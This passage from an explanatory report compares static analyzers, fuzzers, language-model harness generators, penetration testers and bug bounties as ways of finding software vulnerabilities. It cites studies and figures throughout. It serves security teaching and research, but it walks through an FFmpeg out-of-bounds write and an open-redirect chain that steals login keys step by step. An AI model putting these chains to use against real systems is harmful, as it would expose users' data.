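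Poor explanations can also make a tool seem less precise than it is. According to *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, users typically labelled an alert false if it confused them. Coverity sent engineers to product trials partly to stop customers from dismissing serious bugs this way. The product also saved each label and reapplied it when the same alert appeared in a later run, so one mistaken dismissal could hide a real flaw for a long time.

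Developers also mistake false alarms for real problems. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi cite research in which developers were good at recognising real problems but no better than chance at recognising false alarms. In a later study of four products at the telecoms company Ericsson, developers correctly identified only 37.5% of the false alarms. Changing harmless code to "fix" it wastes time and may introduce a new vulnerability.

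### Language models as rule writers and filters

Language models can help with both the rules and the alerts. A team writing taint rules has to know which functions in each outside library bring in untrusted data and which can't safely receive it. No team can label every library by hand, but a language model can make a reasonable guess from a function's name and documentation.

*IRIS* (2025), by Ziyang Li, Saikat Dutta and Mayur Naik, describes a system that combines a language model with CodeQL. The model labels library functions as sources or sinks, and CodeQL uses the labels to trace paths through the program. The model then filters out paths that seem harmless based on the surrounding code. On 120 known vulnerabilities in real Java projects, CodeQL with its usual rules detected 27, and IRIS with GPT-4 detected 55. The average share of false reports was also about 5 percentage points lower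 with IRIS.

IRIS roughly doubled recall without reducing precision, which is unusual because tools often improve one at the expense of the other. It still missed more than half of the vulnerabilities, though it used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a current model might well do better. But the vulnerabilities were already public, so some of them may have been in GPT-4's training data.

Using a language model to filter alerts is probably riskier than using it to list sources and sinks. A person can correct the list once for every later run, but nobody is likely to check the alerts the model discards. When Sun and colleagues had a language model recheck reports from the web scanner Burp, it discarded more real flaws than false alarms. A team could reduce this risk by having the model rank alerts instead of deleting them, or by having a person review a sample of the rejected ones.

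## Fuzzers: millions of generated inputs and a crash detector

A fuzzer's reports usually need less filtering than a static analyzer's, because each one comes with an input that made the program fail. Barton Miller and colleagues introduced fuzzing in 1990, and security teams now use it mostly on software written in C and C++. In these languages, a small mistake about the size of a block of memory can let an attacker read or overwrite the memory next to it.

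### The coverage-guided loop

Suppose the clinic's website lets patients upload a photo, and an image library written in C shrinks it. The library first checks for the eight bytes that begin every PNG file. A file of random bytes would pass that check about once in 18 billion billion tries, so fuzzers usually start from valid files and change them slightly.

Most modern fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input runs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, describe how the two most popular ones, AFL and libFuzzer, use this information. The basic loop is short:

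1. Choose an input from a collection of seeds, which at first might be a few ordinary photos.
2. Mutate it at random, for example by flipping bits, changing numbers, or deleting and copying chunks.
3. Run the program on the result and record which branches of the code it takes.
4. If the program crashes, save the input and report it.
5. If the input reached a new branch, or ran a familiar one much more often than before, add it to the seeds. Otherwise discard it.
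6. Go back to step 1.

Step 5 greatly reduces the number of tries a fuzzer needs. Suppose a flaw lies behind three checks, and one mutation in 10,000 gets past each. Passing all three at once would take about a trillion tries. If the fuzzer saves the first input that passes each check and continues from there, it needs about 10,000 tries per check, or 30,000 in total. In practice it needs more, because it also mutates other seeds. Researchers call this grey-box fuzzing, because the fuzzer has partial information about the code.

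### Harnesses

A fuzzer can run a complete program directly, but a library is a set of functions for other programs to call. To fuzz a library, somebody has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to those functions. According to *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a harness must turn raw bytes into the types the functions accept, call the functions in a meaningful order, handle errors without crashing, and release memory before the next input.

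The harness limits what the fuzzer can reach. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the compression library zlib. One harness called the main compression function but never supplied an optional file header, so the code that handles extra data in that header never ran. No mutation of the input could reach that code. The harness had to switch zlib to the gzip format, then set the header before compressing.

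Harnesses have bugs too. Sheng and colleagues audited 586 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, and found 53 violations of their rules for a correct harness. Maintainers have confirmed 45 of them. Repairing the harnesses exposed two bugs in the libraries they test, one of which had been in OpenSSL for more than 25 years.

### Sanitizers as an oracle

A crash is the simplest sign of a bug for a fuzzer to detect, but many memory errors don't cause one. In Heartbleed, the server read past the end of a message, sent back whatever it found there and kept running. Fuzzing teams therefore usually build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop the program when they detect an error. The best known, AddressSanitizer, puts guard zones around blocks of memory and checks each read and write, so the program stops as soon as it touches a guard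 zone or memory it has already released.

AddressSanitizer is very reliable about whether a memory error happened. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts OSS-Fuzz's false positive rate at near zero. But the harness may have caused the error. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for the video library libaom that used one input byte to choose between two image formats, but always set aside memory for the smaller one. When the fuzzer's input selected the larger format, the library read past the end of that memory. AddressSanitizer correctly reported an illegal read deep inside libaom, but the bug was in the harness.

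Mistakes like this can produce far more false reports than real ones. When Lyu and colleagues tested PromeFuzz, an earlier tool that generates harnesses with a language model, only 0.32% of the bugs it reported were real. Google's near-zero figure therefore depends on good harnesses as well as the sanitizer.

Memory sanitizers can't detect logic flaws. A fuzzer could change 1041 to 1042 in the clinic's web address, go on to download every patient's record, and report nothing, because the server would handle each request without a memory error. If a programmer added a check that crashed the program whenever it returned a record that didn't belong to the logged-in patient, the fuzzer would find the flaw quickly. But a programmer who thought of that check would probably have already built it into the website.

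Some checks need less knowledge of the application. For instance, shrinking a mirrored photo should give the same image as shrinking the photo first and then mirroring it. Researchers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to generate relations for ten OSS-Fuzz projects and built 6,228 valid harnesses from them. Such harnesses let fuzzers detect wrong results that don't cause a crash, though many wrong results don't affect security.

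### Estimating what a quiet campaign has missed

A fuzzer can run forever, so the tester has to decide when to stop. If a campaign has found no crash, the tester needs to estimate how likely the next input is to find one. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrows a method from ecology, treating each input as an animal caught in a survey and the path it takes through the code as its species. If many paths have been taken by only one input, there are probably many more that no input has taken yet.

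The method uses the Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I.J. Good developed while breaking the German navy's Enigma code, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. If the fuzzer has run *n* inputs, and *f*₁ is the number of paths that exactly one input has taken, then

chance that the next input takes a new path ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

The reason is that any of the *n* inputs could have come last, and it would then have discovered a new path only if no other input had taken the same one. This condition holds for *f*₁ of the *n* inputs, so the next input should have a chance of about *f*₁/*n* of discovering a new path.

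Böhme ran AFL with AddressSanitizer on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, and got these figures:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
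| Crashes | 0 | 0 |

No input had crashed the program so far, so one that triggered a memory error would count as a new path. After 24 hours, the chance that the next input would trigger a memory error was therefore at most about 1 in 1.3 million.

AFL was running about 1,400 inputs per second, so it could be expected to find a new path within a quarter of an hour, and that path might contain a flaw. The estimate is therefore not the chance that libjpeg-turbo has a vulnerability. It also covers only the inputs that this fuzzer can generate from these seeds, whereas an attacker who studies the code can build other files by hand.

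A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer has yet to find. It is roughly *f*₁² / 2*f*₂, where *f*₂ is the number of paths that exactly two inputs have taken. After 24 hours *f*₂ was 42, which gives 95² / 84, or about 107 paths. AFL found roughly 300 more by the end of the week, still without a crash. One likely reason for the low estimate is that these formulas assume every input is drawn independently from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer instead builds on its discoveries, and *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that its chance of finding a particular error rises over time.

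The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high if the tester counts pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input can reach many new pieces at once. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an invented example in which the 100th input enters a part of the program that no earlier input had reached. The number of pieces covered by only one input jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 inputs gives 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that covered at least one such piece. There are three, so their estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good-Turing's. A tester who waited for the Good-Turing estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted seven times as much time as one who used their method.

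### Why more machines find few new flaws

Böhme and Falk measured how extra computing power affects fuzzing, using data from almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Finding the same flaws twice as fast takes twice as many machines. With 512 machines, libFuzzer would need less than a minute to find flaws that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding linearly more new flaws in the same time takes exponentially more machines.

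The times for 512 machines were calculated by dividing the times from ordinary campaigns, not measured on 512 machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, so real machines would do somewhat worse.

The result follows from how rare the remaining flaws are. If each input has a probability *p* of triggering a flaw, the chance of finding it within *n* independent inputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 63% when *n* = 1/*p*. Suppose a program has one flaw that typically takes a million inputs to find, another that takes ten million, a third that takes 100 million, and so on. A machine that runs 100 million inputs a day will probably find the first three in a day. Ten machines can find those three in a tenth of a day. In a full day, ten machines will probably also find the fourth, and 100 machines the fifth.

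Real programs don't follow this pattern so neatly. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code than eight did in the same 45 minutes. On the document parser libxml2, coverage rose unexpectedly late in the campaign, so a long period without new coverage doesn't always mean the fuzzer has nothing left to find.

If a campaign ends with no crash, running the same setup for twice as long will probably add little, because the computing needed to find new bugs grows exponentially. The tester would usually do better to change the harness, the seeds or the method. The exponential growth also gives some protection against attackers who use the same setup. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs on 2.5 million. Once Google has fixed those, an attacker with 250 million machines could expect to find at most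 five more in a month. An owner who never runs a fuzzer has no such protection, because attackers can find the easy flaws with little computing.

### OSS-Fuzz and the difficulty of comparing fuzzers

Google launched the OSS-Fuzz service in 2016. By May 2025 it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. Since July 2026, Google has attached AI-written patches to some OSS-Fuzz reports on C and C++ projects.

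The service fuzzes each project in short sessions, by default about ten minutes a day. Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, studied about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects. They found that many of the bugs were already in the code when a project joined, so detection rates were high at first. Coverage kept growing in later sessions. They also cite a 2021 study in which 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found came from recent code changes. This helps explain why short sessions work, since each change can introduce bugs that are still easy to find.

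Comparing fuzzers is harder than counting the bugs each one finds. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), George Klees and colleagues reviewed the experiments in 32 fuzzing papers and found problems in every one. Common faults were running too few trials and counting crashes instead of distinct bugs, even though one bug can produce thousands of crashing inputs.

Repeated trials matter because fuzzers depend on chance. Suppose two equally good fuzzers each have a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw in a day. If a researcher runs each for one day, there is a 50% chance that only one finds it and looks better. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) therefore measures how much results vary between campaigns as well as how many bugs they find.

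The choice of target and time limit also affects how well a fuzzer appears to perform. In Böhme and Falk's data, libFuzzer found a flaw in the networking library c-ares within 20 seconds in all 20 trials. Some other known flaws in the same test suite take weeks to find. A benchmark made up of flaws like the c-ares one would make almost any fuzzer look excellent.

### Harnesses written by language models

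Writing harnesses takes skill, and Google began using language models to do it in 2023. The Hacker News (2024) reported that by late 2024 the model-written harnesses had extended fuzzing to more than 370,000 lines of code that it had not previously covered, across 272 C and C++ projects. One of these harnesses exposed a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. Google said the existing human-written harnesses could not have found it.

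More recent systems automate nearly the whole process. Lyu and colleagues' FuzzAgent starts with only a library's source code. It builds the library, writes harnesses, checks which code they fail to reach and revises them. On 20 libraries, it needed no human help and covered 45% more branches than the OSS-Fuzz harnesses did. By comparison, setting up a new library for PromeFuzz took an average of 12 hours of manual work. FuzzAgent's language model cost an average of $3.17 per library, not counting the computers that ran the fuzzer.

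FuzzAgent reported 128 candidate bugs, of which 102 were real and new, a precision of about 0.80. It does much better than PromeFuzz largely because it inspects the program's memory at the time of the crash. In the libaom case, the sequence of function calls made the crash look like a library bug, and only the values in memory showed that the image format didn't match the allocated space.

Sheng and colleagues instead check each harness before fuzzing begins. Their system, QuartetFuzz, uses a language model to write the harness and then tries to break it with hostile inputs. These checks stopped 44 crashes caused by its own harnesses. The team submitted 42 bug reports to 23 projects. Maintainers confirmed or fixed 29 and rejected 2, and the other 11 had no verdict. Sheng and colleagues report a 4.8% false positive rate, which counts those 11 as real bugs. Among the 31 reports with a verdict,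 the rate was 6.5%, which is still low.

In a later two-week run on libraries related to the Chromium browser, the same team generated 472 harnesses and filed 30 vulnerabilities, 16 of which maintainers had confirmed, according to FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign*. The team rejected another 52 crashes before reporting them. Without that check, most of the reports to maintainers would have been bad. Maintainers were already wary. When Sheng and colleagues offered AI-generated harnesses to 50 OSS-Fuzz projects, 58% never replied, and those who did worried mainly about false alarms from earlier automated tools.

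Gains in coverage can make these systems look better than they are. *Thinking More, Harnessing Better* (2026) introduces SynapseFlow, which reached 4.26 times as many branches as PromeFuzz on 25 projects, but its bug detection rate was only 1.36 times as high. Running a line of code reveals a flaw only if the input also has the values that trigger it.

### A flaw that mutation rarely reaches

FFmpeg, a library that many video services use to decode files, is among the most heavily fuzzed programs. Yet its decoder for H.264, a common video format, had a vulnerability that went undetected from 2010 until an AI model found it in 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the vulnerability works.

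H.264 divides each frame of video into one or more slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring block, but only if that block belongs to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of slice numbers, with one entry for each block position. An attacker can make the check fail as follows:

1. FFmpeg first fills the table with the number 65,535, a marker that means "no slice here yet". Each entry has 16 bits, so this is the largest number it can hold.
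2. The slice counter has 32 bits and no upper limit. Since numbering starts at 0, a frame with 65,536 slices has a slice numbered 65,535.
3. A block in that slice lies at the edge of the frame, where it has no neighbour on one side. The table entry for the missing neighbour still contains the marker.
4. FFmpeg compares the entry with the current slice number. Both are 65,535, so it treats the missing neighbour as a real block in the same slice.
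5. It then writes outside the memory it set aside, and the program crashes.

The marker dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite of the code turned the mistake into a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical, because an attacker can write only a few bytes and would probably struggle to do more than crash the program.

The fuzzers missed this bug because they never generated the right input. AddressSanitizer would have caught the bad write immediately, unlike in the example of the clinic's patient records, where the oracle is the problem. Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, but it runs the same comparison, so a coverage report would list that line as tested.

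Coverage feedback probably gave the fuzzers little help. AFL saves inputs that run a branch more often, but it sorts the counts into ranges, and the highest range is 128 or more. AFL could therefore save nearly every doubling of the number of slices up to 128. Reaching 65,536 takes nine more doublings, and AFL would not save an input for the higher count after any of them. If one mutation in 1,000 doubles the number of slices without breaking the file, the chance of nine in a row is 1 in 10²⁷. That somewhat overstates the difficulty, since AFL might save an input with more slices for an unrelated reason. But the file also has to be large, because every slice needs at least a few bytes, and fuzzers work fastest on small files.

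A programmer could write a generator that produces valid frames with any chosen number of slices, and it would trigger the flaw when set to 65,536. To have a reason to try that number, the programmer would first need to notice that the code uses a 32-bit counter with a 16-bit table.

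## Human penetration testers and exploit developers: how they search and how much they vary

In the libjpeg-turbo experiment, AFL ran more than 100 million inputs in a day. A person testing by hand might manage a few hundred, so each attempt has to start from a guess about what the programmer got wrong. A good guess can expose a flaw that no tool has a rule for. But people guess differently, so two testers can find quite different flaws in the same system.

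### The order of a manual test

Suppose the clinic hires a penetration tester for its website. She starts by learning what the site is for. Patients should see only their own records, and receptionists should be able to book appointments but not read doctors' notes. These rules give her the oracle that a scanner lacks. She asks for two patient accounts and a receptionist's account, so she knows what each should be able to open.

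Next she maps the site by using every page as a patient would. Her browser connects through a proxy, a program that records the traffic between the browser and the server and lets her alter and resend requests. This gives her a list of addresses, the values each one accepts and the accounts that can reach it.

Then she looks for something the programmer may have assumed without enforcing. To check for the patient-record flaw, she logs in as the first patient and requests a record that belongs to the second. If the server sends it, she has confirmed the flaw, because she controls both accounts. If the server refuses, she moves on to another assumption, for example that people go through the booking pages in order.

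The usual way to find vulnerabilities varies with the software. *Vulnerability Discovery Strategies Used in Software Projects* (Bhuiyan, Rahman and Morrison, 2020) compared five open-source projects. For Eclipse, a tool for programmers, and OpenStack, a system for running cloud services, people most often inspected source code and logs. For Chrome, Mozilla and the web language PHP, they most often built malicious files, such as a video or a security certificate.

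### Two minor flaws that open an account

A tester also asks what each small flaw would allow in combination with the others. Suppose the clinic's patients log in through a separate login server. After a login, this server sends the browser back to a return address on the clinic's website, with an access key attached after a # sign. Anyone who holds the key can use the patient's account until the key expires. The tester finds two oddities:

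- The website has a page called `/leave`, which forwards visitors to outside sites such as a pharmacy. It accepts any destination. A scammer could use it to make a link that starts with the clinic's name and leads elsewhere.
- The login server accepts any page on the clinic's website as the return address, when it should accept only the page that handles logins. This seems harmless, since the key still goes to the clinic.

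Together they let an attacker into a patient's account:

1. The attacker writes a link to the login server, with `/leave` as the return address and the attacker's own site as the destination.
2. A patient who is already logged in clicks the link. The login server sees that the return address is on the clinic's website, so it sends the browser there with the patient's key.
3. The `/leave` page forwards the browser to the attacker's site. Browsers normally keep whatever follows the # sign when a server forwards them, so the key goes too.
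4. A script on the attacker's site reads the key, and the attacker uses it to open the patient's record.

A scanner would probably report the first flaw as low severity, because a page like `/leave` is mostly useful for scams. It would probably not report the second at all. To test the login server, it would supply an outside return address, and the server would correctly refuse. The tester gets further because she has a goal, which is to get a key off the clinic's website, and she recognises `/leave` as the missing step. (Newer login systems avoid attaching keys this way, partly because of leaks like this one.)

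### What an exploit developer adds

A tester can often show that a flaw in a website is harmful by sending a few altered requests. Turning a memory error into an exploit can take much longer, and some people specialise in it.

Exploits are hard to write partly because modern operating systems load a program at a random place in memory each time it starts. A flaw may let an attacker overwrite the address of the code the program will run next, but the attacker doesn't know which address to write. An exploit developer therefore looks for a second flaw that leaks an address, perhaps by reading past the end of a block of memory, as Heartbleed did. From one leaked address, the developer can work out where the rest of the program is and which address to write.

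Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, watched 16 experts who work out what programs do without the source code. One of them checks early on for a defence that would mean he needs a leaked address, because he had once gone a long way into an analysis before realising he would need one.

A working exploit proves that a flaw is serious. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since a more skilled developer might succeed, or someone might later find the information leak the exploit needed.

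Finding one flaw also tends to lead to others, because programmers repeat mistakes. After the clinic's tester opens record 1042, she tries the same trick on invoices, test results and the mobile app, and tries changing records as well as reading them. If she has the source code, she can search for every function that loads a record without comparing its owner to the logged-in user. Security people call this variant analysis. She may be able to describe the mistake in a CodeQL query, so that the analyzer finds the remaining cases.

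Fixes are another place to look for variants. One of the 16 experts was studying a system in which Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, had reported vulnerabilities. The developers had added checks in response, and he read those checks line by line to find a way around them. If developers block only the reported attack, a slightly different one may still work.

### How experts search, and what they use tools for

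For an earlier study, *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and other colleagues interviewed 25 people. Some were testers, who examine software before its release, and others were hackers, who examine it afterwards. Both groups followed much the same process and relied heavily on experience.

The 2019 study looked at one part of that process more closely. Each of the 16 experts had at least three years' experience. Eleven mainly looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. They recreated a recent project on a shared screen while an interviewer asked why they took each step. Votipka and colleagues divide the work into three phases. The experts first got an overview of the program, then skimmed the parts that seemed most promising, and finally ran small experiments to answer specific questions. They then returned to skimming with the answers.

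For example, one expert started a program and saw a message that the free version had limited features. There was nowhere to enter a licence code, so he guessed that the program checked the licence over the internet. He then searched the program for the text of the message, expecting to find the check nearby.

| What the experts did | Number out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Listed the program's text and its calls to system functions | 15 |
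| Ran the code under chosen conditions to test a guess | 13 |
| Used a debugger, which pauses a program and shows its memory | 12 |
| Used a decompiler, which turns machine code into something more readable | 9 |
| Fuzzed by choosing the changed inputs themselves | 6 |
| Used an automated fuzzer | 1 |

These counts cover only what came up in sessions that averaged 70 minutes, so some experts may have used tools they didn't mention. All 16 depended on tools, mostly to make the program easier to read and to watch it run, but they decided for themselves where to look. The one who automated his fuzzing did so only after he understood the inputs and knew which parts of the program he cared about.

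According to *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (2019), a talk about organising teams of bug-finders, people in the field often underuse fuzzing. The related paper of the same name attributes some of the difficulty of finding vulnerabilities at scale to the human effort of setting up automated tools. Language models couldn't write fuzzing harnesses at the time, so that obstacle is probably smaller now.

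The experts also skipped most of the code. Votipka and colleagues didn't see anyone read more than 50 lines one by one. One expert started with the largest functions when experience was no guide. Another avoided any function that the program called from a hundred places, since it was probably routine error handling. Shortcuts like these make it possible to search a large program by hand. But if many experts share a shortcut, they will all miss any flaw in the code they skip.

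### How much reviewers differ

Researchers hired 30 developers to manually review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection, XSS and cross-site request forgery. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate.

Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between reviewers may have come from how sure they wanted to be before reporting a flaw. Static analyzers have the same trade-off. The test was small, though, with seven flaws in one application, and the reviewers were web developers, not professional penetration testers.

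Using several reviewers helps, but by less than it would if their chances of finding a flaw were independent. If each reviewer independently had a one in three chance of finding a particular flaw, five reviewers would all miss it with probability (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, and ten would all miss it less than 2% of the time. In practice, groups miss flaws more often than this, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for others. If only a third of reviewers know about a certain kind of flaw, adding more people who don't know about it doesn't help find it.

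Finding security flaws takes attention as well as knowledge. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, 105 of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When asked what they look for in code review, only nine mentioned security. Once the survey brought up the subject, 111 said they always consider it. In a separate experiment, many developers who had missed a flaw found it after researchers told them it was there, but 60 participants still couldn't find it. Penetration testers are at least looking for security problems from the start.

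### What a crowd of bounty hunters finds

Companies can use the differences between people by opening the search to many of them through a bug bounty. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome's program paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, an average of about $1,200 each, and Firefox's paid about $570,000 in 190, an average of about $3,000. The vulnerabilities rewarded made up 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. The most common number of rewards per recipient was one.

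Each bounty program cost about as much per day as one member of a browser security team. Network Computing reported that the bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring staff to find the same flaws. That estimate is probably too high, because it counts only the rewards and leaves out the staff who check reports and the unpaid work of hunters who found nothing.

Many people hunt for bug bounties. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of newcomers to Google's program never find a real bug, and that most reports don't lead to one.

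Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied how the number of hunters affects the number of finds. They used data from 35 public programs on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations. Across those programs,

number of bugs found ∝ (number of hunters)^1.10

so a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues think the reason is that each hunter brings a different mix of skills and habits. Extra fuzzing machines bring much smaller gains, because they only add more of the same search.

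However, the formula compares different programs, and a large company with a lot of buggy software will attract more hunters. It doesn't show that any one program would find twice as many bugs if it had twice as many hunters.

The data on individual hunters are better evidence that each person runs out of ideas. Within one program, the chance of finding a *k*th bug fell roughly as *k*^−1.85, while a hunter's total earnings after *k* bugs grew as *k*^1.40. A tenth bug is therefore about 1.4% as likely as a first, and total earnings after ten bugs are about 25 times the first reward. This makes the expected payoff of aiming for ten bugs in one program about 0.35 times that of aiming for one (0.014 × 25). Across all the programs together, the ratio is about 1.5, so hunters do better by moving between programs.

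For each new program that opened in a month, an existing program received a little over one fewer report that month. Within a typical program, finds peaked within weeks of the launch and then declined. On the fitted curve, the rate fell to about 40% of the first week's rate by week 10 and 16% by week 100. This decline may only mean that bounty hunters have left, though a company could easily take it as a sign that its software is getting safer. The Good-Turing method can't separate the two explanations, because it needs the number of attempts and a bounty program only records reports.

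Maillart and colleagues recommend focusing on recruiting new bug hunters instead of keeping successful ones. Higher rewards can help with both. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues, who all worked at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The number of vulnerabilities found rose from about 37 to 50 a month. The increase was much larger in the most sensitive group of products, where hunters found six vulnerabilities in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it.

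The number of new hunters hardly changed, but a few of them were very productive, and established hunters turned to more valuable targets. The figures for the most sensitive products are small, and Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud services in October 2024. This may explain part of the increase, but a tenfold rise in the monthly rate would be hard to explain that way.

Even a large crowd of bug hunters can search in the wrong places. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) compared vulnerabilities in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. Outside hunters, the companies' own teams and real attackers found significantly different kinds. This is a good reason for a company to have both a bounty and an internal team, and the company should pay larger bounties for the kinds of flaw attackers use.

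### Cost, scope and repeatability

Penetration tests typically cost from $1,000 to more than $100,000, according to *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*. Most of that pays for skilled people's time. Votipka and colleagues cite an experiment in which people needed an average of 39 minutes to answer common questions about fragments of decompiled code shorter than 150 lines. In *RE-mind* (2022), 72 novices and experts spent an average of nearly four hours each on two unfamiliar programs.

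*A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery* (Votipka, 2020) notes that skilled people are also scarce. AI has not removed the shortage. As of November 2, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities found by its models, and it described human triage and review as the rate-limiting step.

People get tired and lose track of things, too. One of the 16 experts said he could usually hold two operations on a variable in his head and wrote down anything longer. The experienced reverse engineers interviewed for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020) worked under immense time pressure and had trouble keeping track of their hypotheses and results. A tester who loses track may repeat an experiment or forget a promising idea. A tired tester is also likely to check the two-hundredth form less carefully than the first, whereas a scanner checks every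 form the same way.

Because time is limited, the client and the testers agree on what to leave out. Hypothesis (2024), which makes software for annotating web pages, published a test report that lists six machines, all apparently test copies of its services. The testers used Burp and an ordinary browser. They also read source code, but only in key areas such as logins, input checks and the handling of passwords. These are sensible choices, and most clients couldn't afford a full review. But an attacker can still use a flaw in code the testers didn't read or on a machine they didn't test.

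Manual tests are also hard to repeat. In 2002, a university instructor had graduate students spend three to six hours auditing a program of their choice, and about half found at least one security flaw. The result alone doesn't show whether a student who found nothing picked a well-written program or searched it badly. Clients who pay for a test every year have the same problem. If the first tester finds twelve flaws and a different one finds four a year later, the software may have improved, or the second tester may have been less skilled or had other habits. Written test cases make the comparison fairer, but only for flaws that somebody thought of in advance. Hiring the same tester again removes one source of variation, but the tester brings the same habits and blind spots.

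## Experiments that ran people and tools on the same software

Researchers can compare people and tools more fairly by running several methods on the same version of the same program. Few have done this on real software because it takes a lot of work. The largest experiment took four graduate students a total of eleven months full-time and twenty months part-time, and a whole class contributed its coursework.

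### Three medical-record systems

In 2011, Austin and Williams compared four methods on two systems that store patient records, OpenEMR and Tolven. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques* (Austin and colleagues, 2013) added a third system, PatientOS. The systems had about 280,000 to 490,000 lines of code each. The researchers tested all three by hand, in both the systematic and the exploratory style, and ran a static analyzer on their code. They also ran a scanner on OpenEMR and Tolven, but it couldn't test PatientOS, which is not a web application.

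Austin and colleagues sorted the vulnerabilities into design flaws, such as a missing login check, and coding bugs. Systematic testing found the most design flaws, and static analysis found the most coding bugs. No method found every type of vulnerability, and the methods mostly found different vulnerabilities. They therefore recommended using at least systematic testing and static analysis.

Systematic testing succeeded partly because of its checklist. Of the 137 test cases for each system, 58 were about logging and auditing, such as whether the system records who opened a patient's file. A scanner that examines only web pages can hardly detect that such a record is missing. With fewer of these cases, systematic testing might have had a smaller lead.

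Exploratory testing found few vulnerabilities. Six people found eight in OpenEMR. One person spent 15 hours on Tolven and found none, and 14 hours of testing on PatientOS revealed one.

### Four methods on OpenMRS

Elder and colleagues repeated the comparison on OpenMRS, which has about four million lines of code and serves clinics and hospitals in countries including Haiti, Tanzania and Bangladesh. They applied the four methods as follows:

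- **Systematic testing:** students and researchers wrote and ran 131 test cases, mostly from an OWASP checklist.
- **Exploratory testing:** 62 students on a graduate security course each spent three hours looking for vulnerabilities and recorded the session on video.
- **Scanners:** researchers ran ZAP and the unnamed commercial scanner, starting from six of the written test cases.
- **Static analyzers:** researchers ran two tools on all 43 modules of the standard OpenMRS application, using the default rules.

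| | Systematic manual | Exploratory manual | Scanners | Static analyzers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities found | 37 | 185 | 23 | 823 |
| More severe ones | 32 | 165 | 17 | 142 |
| Found by no other method | 11 | 157 | 13 | 822 |
| Found per hour | 0.69 | 2.22 | 0.55 | 1.17 |

The hourly rates come from the students' reports of their work with all four methods. The other rows come from the main comparison, in which researchers ran the tools and checked every result.

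The four methods together found 1,033 vulnerabilities. The static analyzers found about 80% of them, but only 17% of those were in the more severe group, compared with 89% of the vulnerabilities found by exploratory testing. The methods also found different kinds of flaws, as the counts of more severe vulnerabilities show.

| More severe flaws | Systematic manual | Exploratory manual | Scanners | Static analyzers |
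|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, including XSS | 5 | 119 | 11 | 24 |
| Broken access control | 2 | 15 | 0 | 28 |
| Logins and passwords | 13 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Misconfiguration | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Logging and monitoring | 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Systematic testing found few vulnerabilities, but they spanned all nine OWASP categories that the study covered, while each of the other methods found vulnerabilities in seven. A tester who works through a checklist has to test the password rules even if another part of the site looks more likely to be vulnerable.

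### What the totals depend on

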